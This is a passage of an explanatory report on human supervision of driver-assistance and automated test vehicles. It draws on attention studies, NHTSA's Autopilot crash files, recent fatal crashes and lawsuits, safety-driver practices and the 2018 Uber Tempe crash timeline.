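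The last column is a reason for caution, because group B's ten drivers together used Pilot Assist for only 36 minutes in the second fortnight. Their 24.7 per cent is therefore about nine minutes of distraction. The increase was statistically significant in group B, but the odds could have grown by a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to 15.8. In group A the increase narrowly missed significance. The evidence that inattention grows over weeks is therefore much weaker than the headline "more than doubled" implies. There is stronger evidence that some drivers are very inattentive with Level 2 systems, because group C provided almost 26 hours of Pilot Assist driving.

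Drivers also learn what they can do without the car intervening. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used a system like its Autopilot. Autopilot in these cars sensed force on the steering wheel and did not use a camera to check the driver's eyes. If it detected no force for a while, it flashed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The researchers recorded 3,858 reminders on 1,233 trips and 16 lockouts.

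Over the month, the drivers responded to reminders faster and let fewer of them escalate. But they also looked away more, did more unrelated things and triggered more first-stage reminders. They had apparently learned how long they could ignore the road before the car issued a reminder, and that nudging the wheel would let them ignore it for that long again. A company that counted only escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

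### Why the findings seem to conflict

Fridman and colleagues measured whether drivers responded to situations that ended in a disengagement, while the other researchers measured what drivers did with their eyes and hands, mostly when nothing was happening. Both findings could easily describe the same driver, who checks messages on an empty road and looks up when brake lights come on ahead. That strategy works as long as problems come with noticeable warning signs and the driver judges well when to look up.

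Supervision works less well when the car fails on a quiet road. The drivers in the MIT data had frequent practice, because they met a tricky situation about every 13 miles with Autopilot on, most of them the kind a driver can see coming. Someone whose car has not needed help for months has much less practice. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involve experienced users who have grown complacent. In a month, a few dozen volunteers are unlikely to encounter even one failure on a quiet road, so neither kind of study can measure how people handle it.

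### What the Autopilot crash files contain

Crash files cover the failures that small studies miss. The US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles, and expanded it the next year as EA22-002. It reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, then closed the case in April 2024 and published its findings in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

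The total of 956 crashes is a poor measure of how many Autopilot was responsible for. NHTSA excluded 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had no connection with the crash, or the agency could not tell what had happened. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people.

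For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least 5 seconds to react. Drivers in the BMW simulator who heard a tone 5 seconds ahead began braking after about 2 seconds, but the Tesla drivers had no tone. In the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked only in the last second or not at all, and 78 per cent steered only in the last second or not at all.

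A driver may see a stationary car far ahead without realising that it has stopped. At 120 km/h, when the car is 10 seconds ahead, it is 333 metres away and expands in the driver's view by only 0.03 degrees per second, a twentieth of the rate that the Volvo drivers saw when the lead car moved aside. But one second before impact, it expands about a hundred times as fast, at 3 degrees per second, so slow expansion cannot explain why so many drivers had still not braked by then.

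Ordinary distraction doesn't explain these crashes either, because a glance of 2 or 3 seconds, like those Morando and colleagues recorded, ends well before the car reaches a hazard that is visible for 8 seconds. The drivers had either looked away for much longer or seen the hazard and waited for the car to act, as some of Volvo's track drivers did. Fortune (2022) reported that NHTSA had found, at an earlier stage of the investigation, that many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required. Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact on average, far too late to serve as a takeover request.

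Another 111 crashes followed what NHTSA calls an inadvertent override. The driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel the automatic steering without realising it, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than 5 seconds after the override. Other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched its steering off, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

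NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined a permissive system with weak checks on the driver. In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla had by then recalled the affected cars to add stronger controls. NHTSA immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

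### Failures without a denominator

The hazard times describe only the occasions on which supervision failed, so they don't measure how well people supervise Autopilot overall. With 59 crashes, Tesla drivers would have missed about 1 per cent of such hazards if they met 6,000 that the car did not handle, or one in 100,000 if they met 6 million. The crash files are compatible with either figure because they don't include drivers who looked up and braked.

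The files also have no comparison group. People driving by hand also hit stationary vehicles that they could have seen for 5 seconds, and NHTSA did not apply the same analysis to those crashes. The investigation does establish that when supervision fails, drivers usually have time to respond but hardly react.

The MIT camera studies recorded thousands of successes and NHTSA's crash files contain hundreds of failures, but the two are hard to combine because they cover different drivers, roads and software versions. NHTSA also found that the crash count was incomplete. A Tesla transmits crash data to the company only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and usually only if an airbag or similar device has fired.

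### How much time drivers had in four crashes

Individual investigations can show whether the driver had time to prevent a crash. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry that was crossing the road. The US regulator, NHTSA, estimated that the lorry had been visible for at least 7 seconds, but the driver neither braked nor steered. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the US Senate, Robert Sumwalt (2019), then chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), described a very similar fatal crash at Delray Beach in March 2019. Both roads had cross traffic, for which Tesla had not designed Autopilot. Tesla told the NTSB, which investigates crashes but does not regulate carmakers, that such limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because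 the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. NHTSA's files include a third crash, in Virginia in 2023, in which a Tesla hit a turning lorry.

Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving on approved roads and relies on a camera to watch the driver. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary cars at motorway speed, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, and three people died. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that a witness in San Antonio changed lanes to avoid the stopped car, then saw in her mirror another vehicle hit it. It also reports that the driver ahead of the Ford in Philadelphia swerved clear but lost control and hit the barriers. That hazard was therefore difficult even for a driver who responded.

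In both Ford crashes, neither the driver nor the automation braked or steered (CNN, 2026). According to Particle.news' *NTSB Sets March 31 Hearing on Ford BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, a digest of the investigators' files, the San Antonio driver looked at the centre screen for most of the last 5 seconds and got two alerts to look ahead. In Philadelphia, the camera system registered the driver's eyes as on the road, although a photograph from 2 seconds before impact appears to show a raised phone. The NTSB named the Philadelphia driver's alcohol impairment in the probable cause, but found that overreliance on the automation had contributed to both crashes.

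Three people died in China's Anhui province in March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at night, where roadworks had closed its lane. According to the log that Xiaomi published a few days later, the car was driving itself at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle and began to slow. About a second later, the driver had taken over and was steering and braking. The car hit the barrier 2 to 4 seconds after the warning, at roughly 97 km/h.

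| Crash | Time the driver had | Driver's response |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Williston, 2016 | Lorry visible for at least 7 s | None |
| Ford, San Antonio, 2024 | Long enough for a witness to change lanes; two alerts in the last 5 s | None |
| Ford, Philadelphia, 2024 | Long enough for the driver ahead to swerve clear | None |
| Xiaomi, Anhui, 2025 | 2 to 4 s from the warning | Took over in about 1 s |

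The Xiaomi driver took over faster than the average of 2.72 seconds in the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled. But a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 65 metres to stop from 116 km/h, and judging by the log, between 30 and 90 metres remained at takeover. Even an immediate emergency stop might not have been enough, and the driver pressed the brake only about a third of the way. A Level 2 driver is supposed to notice roadworks without a warning, and earlier in the drive the car had alerted this driver about distraction and about having hands off the wheel. The log comes from the manufacturer and records events only to the nearest second, so it cannot be used to determine how early a watchful driver could have seen the closure.

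The San Antonio driver ignored two warnings, so better ones might have helped only if he had heeded them. In Anhui an earlier warning could have helped substantially, but the car would have had to detect the closure sooner. More alert drivers could probably have prevented all four crashes, but the studies of owners give little reason to expect drivers to be that alert.

### Investigations and court cases up to late 2026

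Tesla has since put more effort into Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that also handles city streets. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million cars with FSD. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the car had run a red light. NHTSA had begun examining FSD crashes in poor visibility a year earlier.

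Running a red light gives the supervisor very little time. If a car pulls away from the line at 2 metres per second squared and the crossing traffic is 10 metres ahead, it gets there in

√(2 × 10 / 2) = 3.2 seconds.

In that time the driver has to notice that the car is moving, realise that the light is still red and brake. Until the car moves, it looks the same as one that is waiting correctly.

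A key question in some recent cases is whether the driver or the automation was in control. In June 2026, NHTSA began investigating a crash in Texas in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* reports that the driver had told sheriff's deputies he was using driver assistance. In July, the NTSB established that a driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash that NHTSA was also investigating, according to Campbell (2026), *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. A crash report that lists only "engaged" or "overridden" does not show whether an override was a reasonable correction, a slip of the foot or a misunderstanding about what the car was still doing.

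Two crashes in October 2025 reversed the usual pattern. In both, a 2020 Model 3 with driver assistance engaged had stopped completely in a live motorway lane when another vehicle hit it, and the Tesla's driver died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) places one in Florida at about 9.25 p.m. and the other in Arizona just after 3 a.m. At the end of August 2026, the news site Electrek matched both crashes to Tesla's filings to NHTSA, in which Tesla had blacked out the crash narrative and the software version as confidential.

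The reason for the stops matters, but the public filings do not show what it was. The system may have braked for something that was not there, in which case the human fallback had to correct the car's error. Or the drivers may have been asleep or ill, and the cars may have slowed down after a series of unanswered reminders, as Autopilot did in the same model in the trial by Mueller and colleagues. In that case the human had already failed, and stopping in the lane was the car's fallback.

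Other fatal crashes were also only partly disclosed. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described one in New Jersey, again with a redacted report. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three others. A system being engaged does not mean it caused the crash, since another vehicle was at fault in 165 of the crashes in EA22-002. But without the narrative, nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can tell how long the driver had to respond.

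Courts have had to divide the blame between driver and manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

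Tesla appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The limit would reduce the punitive damages to roughly $130 million. The jury held McGee mostly responsible, but it evidently did not think his failure to supervise the car relieved Tesla of all responsibility.

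### Do supervised cars crash less?

Manufacturers respond that their cars are safer with these systems than without. In its safety report for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it and one per 702,000 miles for US driving as a whole. General Motors said the same year that customers had driven 700 million miles hands-free with its Super Cruise system, with no crashes attributed to the technology.

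The General Motors claim depends on what "attributed" means. At Level 2 the driver is responsible for catching the system's errors, so a company can attribute almost any crash to the driver.

Tesla's comparison with the average car is weak. The company generally counts crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes. If a company counts only those crashes for its own cars but all police-reported crashes for everyone else, its cars will look 5.6 times safer (1 / 0.18) even if they are no different. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and most have automatic emergency braking, which reduces crashes whether or not Autopilot is on.

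Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids most of these problems, but drivers use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose that careful drivers have one serious crash per 4 million miles on motorways and one per million elsewhere, and that Autopilot makes no difference at all. If 95 per cent of Autopilot miles but only 30 per cent of manual miles are on motorways, the crash rates per million miles are

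Autopilot: 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.29, or one crash per 3.5 million miles

manual: 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 1 = 0.78, or one crash per 1.3 million miles.

With these invented figures, Autopilot would appear 2.7 times safer even if it prevented no crashes. They would not account for all of Tesla's 6.4, and the system may provide some real benefit. But drivers also tend to switch it off in snow, roadworks and confusing junctions, so the most dangerous miles on any type of road count as manual driving.

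Crashes just after a disengagement are also hard to classify. Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on at any time in the 5 seconds before impact. This rule is sensible for frontal crashes, because Autopilot typically disengaged less than a second before impact. But it would have counted as manual driving up to 12 of the 55 crashes involving inadvertent overrides that NHTSA studied in detail.

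A fair test would compare the same drivers on the same roads in similar conditions, with and without the system, and count crashes of every severity. Tesla has the mileage data for much of this comparison but has not published it in a form others can check. Independent researchers have good evidence that automatic emergency braking and similar features prevent crashes, but Mueller and colleagues caution against assuming that systems that steer for the driver's convenience also prevent them.

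Even a fair crash rate would measure the car and driver together. If the automation makes few errors, the rate can be low even when the driver catches hardly any of them. To find out how well people supervise, researchers would need to know how often the car erred and how often the driver stepped in. Manufacturers probably record much of this every time someone takes over.

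## What is known about professional safety drivers

Most owners of automated cars get no training in supervising them. A company that tests automated cars on public roads can select its safety drivers, train them, limit their hours and film them at work. These drivers are paid to watch the road and ought to be better at it than owners, but most of the evidence about them comes from interviews and the companies' own filings.

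### Training, crews and hours

AVSC (2019) is a voluntary best practice for safety drivers of Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles, published by an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. Candidates need at least three years' driving experience and a recent record free of serious traffic offences. They train in a classroom and then on a closed course, and must pass written and practical tests before training under supervision on public roads. On the closed course, trainers make the system fail on purpose so that drivers can practise taking over. The consortium rules out deliberate failures on public roads.

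The safety driver's only responsibility is safety. For early testing, the consortium recommends a second person to help monitor the system, and the driver can tell this co-driver what to record in the trip notes. Neither may use a personal phone while the car drives itself. The company should also monitor the driver's alertness, gaze, head position and hands, ideally with immediate warnings. The hands should be on or near the wheel. The list omits feet, although a foot resting on the floor takes longer to reach the brake. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 metres every half second. A company without immediate warnings may review recordings from time to time instead. This can identify a habitually inattentive driver, but it can't prevent a crash during the recorded trip.

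Two interview studies describe safety drivers' work. *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 26 safety drivers from eight companies in China. *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) is based on interviews with the six experienced bus drivers who supervised an automated minibus in Oxfordshire.

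| | AVSC guidance | Drivers in China | UK bus trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Classroom, closed course and road, with tests | Weeks to months, with exams | Under two days, no formal test |
| Time supervising | 2 hours, then a 15-minute break | Usually up to 1 hour | 1 to 2 hours, then swap |
| Crew | Two in early testing | One, sometimes with engineers | Usually two |
| Driver's other duties | None | Sometimes data recording, debugging or maintenance | Passengers and timetable |

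The extra duties are a concern because people in the 1993 complacency experiment missed failures only when they had other tasks. A second crew member can take over these duties but costs another salary. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one before the Tempe crash.

The two-hour baseline also looks long, since the vigilance decrement is typically complete within 35 minutes. AVSC acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for this job and refers companies to the legal limits for pilots, train crews and lorry drivers. But lorry drivers have to keep steering, which probably helps them stay alert.

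SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), known as J3018, incorporates the consortium's guidance and recommends pairing novices with experienced testers. Since July 2026, examiners have been able to certify safety drivers' skills under SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026).

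### Takeover times in the California reports

California makes companies that test automated cars report their disengagements every year. At first they also had to report how long the driver took to take control. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first reports, which cover September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times, while other companies that reported times gave upper limits, such as "less than 1 second".

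The last column of the table estimates the share of slow takeovers, assuming the same log-normal distribution as for the BMW simulator data.

| Company | Takeovers after a system failure | Mean | SD | Estimated share above 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 165 | 0.83 s | 0.53 s | 0.6% |
| Mercedes-Benz | 487 | 0.84 s | 0.90 s | 3% |

The two means are almost identical, and close to the 0.82 seconds an earlier study found for braking in ordinary test cars. But Mercedes-Benz's times vary much more, so its drivers may have had about five times as many slow takeovers. At 50 km/h, a car travels 42 metres in 3 seconds.

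A 2019 analysis by Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi covered 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated their 1.14-second average from the same data. A simple average of four means with that range would be at least 1.40 seconds, so the lower figure must give more weight to manufacturers that reported many quick takeovers, which makes it a poor guide to a typical company.

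All these times understate how long a safety driver needs when the car gives no warning. California's rule starts the timing when the car alerts the driver to a failure, so it leaves out the time needed to notice a problem unaided. About 96 per cent of the takeovers that Dixit and colleagues timed followed system failures, which the car typically announces. When the driver initiates a takeover, there is no alert, so a company reporting a time has to choose its own starting point.

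As in the simulator studies, the average response times exclude drivers who failed to intervene, so a safety driver could respond to every alert in 0.8 seconds and still miss half the failures that trigger no alert.

Dixit and colleagues found that takeover times rose with each company's total mileage, and they attribute this to growing trust in the automation. The correlations, 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, were statistically significant, but mileage accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in takeover times. Because the mileage is a company total, the rise could come from new drivers or new routes. California required takeover times only in early versions of the reports, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), so later reports cannot be used to determine whether trust is the cause.

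### How often the car errs and how often the driver misses it

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the car and its safety driver as one system. The danger to other road users then depends on a product:

uncorrected errors per km = dangerous errors per km × share of errors the driver fails to correct.

The two factors are linked, as in the earlier example of a system that improved tenfold. The following figures, also invented, extend that example to the point where the car hardly needs a driver.

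| Car makes a dangerous error every | Driver misses | One error goes uncorrected every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 1% | 100,000 km |
| 10,000 km | 10% | 100,000 km |
| 100,000 km | 50% | 200,000 km |
| 1,000,000 km | 90% | 1.1 million km |

Between the first and second rows, the car becomes ten times better and the driver ten times worse, so the risk is unchanged. The driver's decline cannot offset the car's improvement indefinitely, because a driver who already misses 10 per cent of errors can get at most ten times worse. Eventually the car is so good that the driver matters little. The difficult period is in the middle, when errors are too rare to keep the driver alert but still too common for the car to be safe alone.

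If Koopman and Osyk are right, a company should increase supervision as its car improves during this middle period, for example by putting two people in it instead of one, even though the company might reasonably think a better car needs less supervision. AVSC agrees to the extent that it expects driver monitoring to become more important as failures become rarer.

Koopman and Osyk want companies to make a safety case, a structured argument that their testing is safe enough. It should show that the driver is alert, can respond in time and handles failures adequately, and that the car's failures are ones a person can supervise. Even an excellent driver cannot correct some errors. If a car suddenly steers towards a cyclist 1 metre away with a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it covers that metre in 1 second. The car would give no alert in this case, and the Google and Mercedes-Benz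 drivers needed most of a second just to respond to one.

The share of dangerous errors that safety drivers miss is hard to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no higher than 1 per cent, a company's drivers would have to correct about 300 such errors in a row. If one occurs every 10,000 km, that takes 3 million km of testing, and the software would probably change several times before the testing was finished.

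### The record of supervised testing

Google came closest to measuring what its drivers prevented. It reported 69 occasions on which drivers took over for safety reasons without a prompt from the car, then simulated what would have happened if they had not. According to Dixit and colleagues, 13 of these would have ended in collisions. Google's cars drove 424,331 miles in that period, so the drivers averted about one collision every 33,000 miles.

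Google's cars were involved in nine collisions in that time, none of which was the automated car's fault. Even if the drivers caught all 13 of the car's dangerous errors, 13 cases are too few to rule out a true miss rate as high as 21 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). In February 2016, soon after this period, a Google car in automated mode hit another vehicle after wrongly predicting that the vehicle would give way. The safety driver did not prevent the minor collision.

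Larger datasets also suggest that safety drivers work well as the fallback. None of the 2,578 disengagements that nine companies reported in California for 2016 led to an accident, according to Automotive IQ's *How much testing will prove automated cars are safe?*. A later analysis by Boggs and colleagues, summarised in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, covered 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, or about one crash for every 1,300 disengagements. Many of those crashes may have had nothing to do with the safety driver, since other road users caused nearly all the early ones.

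These figures are good evidence that trained people can supervise imperfect cars on public roads with few serious crashes. But like the MIT data on Tesla owners, they leave out harmless errors that nobody noticed, so we can't tell from them what share of errors drivers miss.

The early successes also come partly from cars that needed help often. Mercedes-Benz reported 980 disengagements per 1,000 miles, almost one a mile. Brad Templeton argues in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* that frequent intervention keeps people alert, citing cruise control users, who have to act every few miles and rarely forget to brake. By the end of the period, Google reported only 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 5,600 miles. A safety driver who covered 100 miles a shift, five days a week, would experience one about every 11 weeks. Google's record is therefore more relevant to today's test cars than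 Mercedes-Benz's, but it is based on far fewer errors.

### What safety drivers say about their work

Safety drivers report much better attention than vigilance research would predict. Of the 26 drivers in China, 24 told Chu and colleagues that supervising took much more attention than driving by hand. Few said their attention declined over time, and some said it improved, although long concentration left them tired. The UK bus drivers said they were never bored, had no trouble concentrating and were less tired than after an ordinary shift.

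Short stints and busy streets could explain some of this. Safety drivers can also be hurt in a crash or lose their jobs, unlike volunteers in a simulator. But people often don't notice their own lapses, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers may not have wanted to admit them. The bus drivers were proud to have been chosen and hoped to take part in the next trial. Flower and colleagues did not measure takeover times or eye movements, so their study cannot show whether the drivers were as attentive as they felt.

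At first the bus drivers took over "for every small reason", but after some weeks one driver put it at once or twice a circuit. The bus had improved, so much of the change was probably justified. However, one driver said the bus mounted the kerb at a roundabout while he held back because it usually corrected itself. Volvo's track drivers waited for much the same reason before they hit the inflatable car. The bus trial had no safety incidents, but it lasted only 12 weeks and ran at no more than 40 mph (64 km/h).

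Some companies put test data first and asked their drivers to be less quick to intervene, because an early takeover prevents engineers from seeing what the car would have done. Others told drivers to take over at the first doubt. A driver who waits to see whether the car will cope uses up part of the time budget, so a company that asks for this needs to know how much time is left. The drivers said they ignored instructions to wait in emergencies. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car might be making the right decision.

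Drivers also have to relearn the car's weaknesses whenever the software changes. One told Chu and colleagues that engineers gave only a rough idea of each new version and did not know when it might malfunction. Another nearly hit an obstacle while testing a fault that an engineer had said was fixed. Yet the companies tended to hold drivers responsible. Eight of the 26 drivers said they could be punished or dismissed for an accident, and drivers got penalty points on their licences for traffic offences caused by the automated system. One said that drivers who take over just before a crash may be blamed for causing it, even though failing to take over would mean not doing their job. These penalties may encourage alertness, but they also give drivers a reason not to report near misses that engineers need to know about.

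### Tesla's robotaxi monitors and remote operators

Tesla's robotaxi service launched in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). The observers generally sat on the passenger side, where there is no steering wheel or brake pedal. An observer there can tell the car to stop but cannot easily steer it around something, so even a very attentive one can correct fewer errors than a conventional safety driver.

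Tesla has since begun carrying passengers without an observer. In early September 2026, its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, started taking passengers in Austin. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NHTSA was in contact with the company about the rollout. If a Cybercab needs a human driver, that person has to drive it remotely.

Tesla reported to NHTSA that a Model Y stopped in a dead-end street in Houston in May 2026 and needed help to leave. The remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph (3 km/h). Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that this was the first crash for which Tesla listed the driver as "Remote", although remote operators had been involved in two earlier ones, in July 2025 and January 2026. According to 金融界's *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员*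 (2026), an AI-generated news item that puts the total at 22 reports by July, Tesla had previously left the driver field blank or listed an operator inside the car. A count of remote crashes based on that field alone would therefore have found none before the Houston crash.

Motorhead (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that by late November, NHTSA's data included five cases in which remote operators had intervened. Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, thinks these cases cast doubt on the company's claim to have reached Level 4. Whether they do depends on what the car had done before the operator took over, because even a Level 4 car may need help to get going again after it has brought itself to safety. The Houston car had already stopped, so the operator was not acting as its fallback.

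A remote operator who joins after the car has stopped has not been following the drive and has to understand the scene from video. At 2 mph the operator has time to do that, and the car travels only about 20 centimetres during a video delay of a quarter of a second. At 30 mph (48 km/h) it travels more than 3 metres in the same time. An operator who waits for a call from the car also cannot correct an error that the car does not detect. According to the NHTSA filing reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a Tesla robotaxi carrying two passengers in Dallas drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph in September 2026, and one passenger later said they had sought medical care. An attentive person at the wheel might have steered around the pothole or slowed down.

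Companies have little guidance on choosing, training or supervising remote operators. SAE International left remote safety drivers out of J3018 in 2020 because too little was known about this kind of testing to offer even preliminary advice.

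## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle death in Tempe

Records of supervised testing mostly leave out the errors that safety drivers miss, but one is documented in great detail because it killed someone. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was alone at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle. At 9.58 p.m. on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, the car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Herzberg died at the scene. Her death was the first involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

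The car logged how its software classified Herzberg, and a camera recorded where Vasquez was looking. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the two records.

### The last six seconds

The car was driving itself in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h) and was coming out of a gentle left-hand bend. Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left. There was no crosswalk, but street lamps lit the road.

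| Before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | – | – | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg 107 m ahead |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Car reaches the straight, 74 m from the point of impact |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | |
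| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking, with no alert |
| About 1 s | – | – | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends and an alert sounds |
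| 0.02 s | – | – | Vasquez steers |
| 0 s | – | – | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Those positions would have shown Herzberg moving towards the car's lane. Without them, the software alternated between treating her as stationary and expecting her to travel along the next lane, out of the car's way.

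The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing only from her observed movement, and only while her classification stayed the same. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked.

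Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software first suppressed braking for one second. Uber added this pause because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the car alerted the driver when the pause began, but the NTSB states that it gave no alert. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually.

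Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, which was longer than the time left. If the car had started braking at once within these limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 50 km/h. The larger problem was that the software did not identify the danger until 4.4 seconds after first detecting her.

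### An alert too late to use

When the alert sounded, the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.18 seconds later, too soon to be responding to the sound, so she was probably responding to what she had seen when she looked up. She steered about a second after looking up, close to the average of 0.8 seconds that Google and Mercedes-Benz reported for their safety drivers.

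This was in effect a silent failure for Vasquez. Even a driver who responded in 0.8 seconds and braked as hard as the car allowed would have needed an alert about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time.

The car alerted Vasquez that the automation was disengaging 19 minutes 25 seconds before the crash, and she took control 3 seconds later. She recorded the event on the car's tablet and switched the automation back on. Her phone was already streaming a television show, so she could respond to an alert with the show playing.

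If the car had issued a takeover request when it first detected Herzberg, the same 3-second response would have left Vasquez 48 metres from her, more than twice the distance the car needed to stop. But the software predicted no conflict at that moment, so nothing would have triggered a request. Drivers would soon start ignoring a system that alerted them to every object it could not classify. A single response to a routine disengagement is also weak evidence of how fast Vasquez would have reacted in an emergency.

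### What Vasquez was looking at

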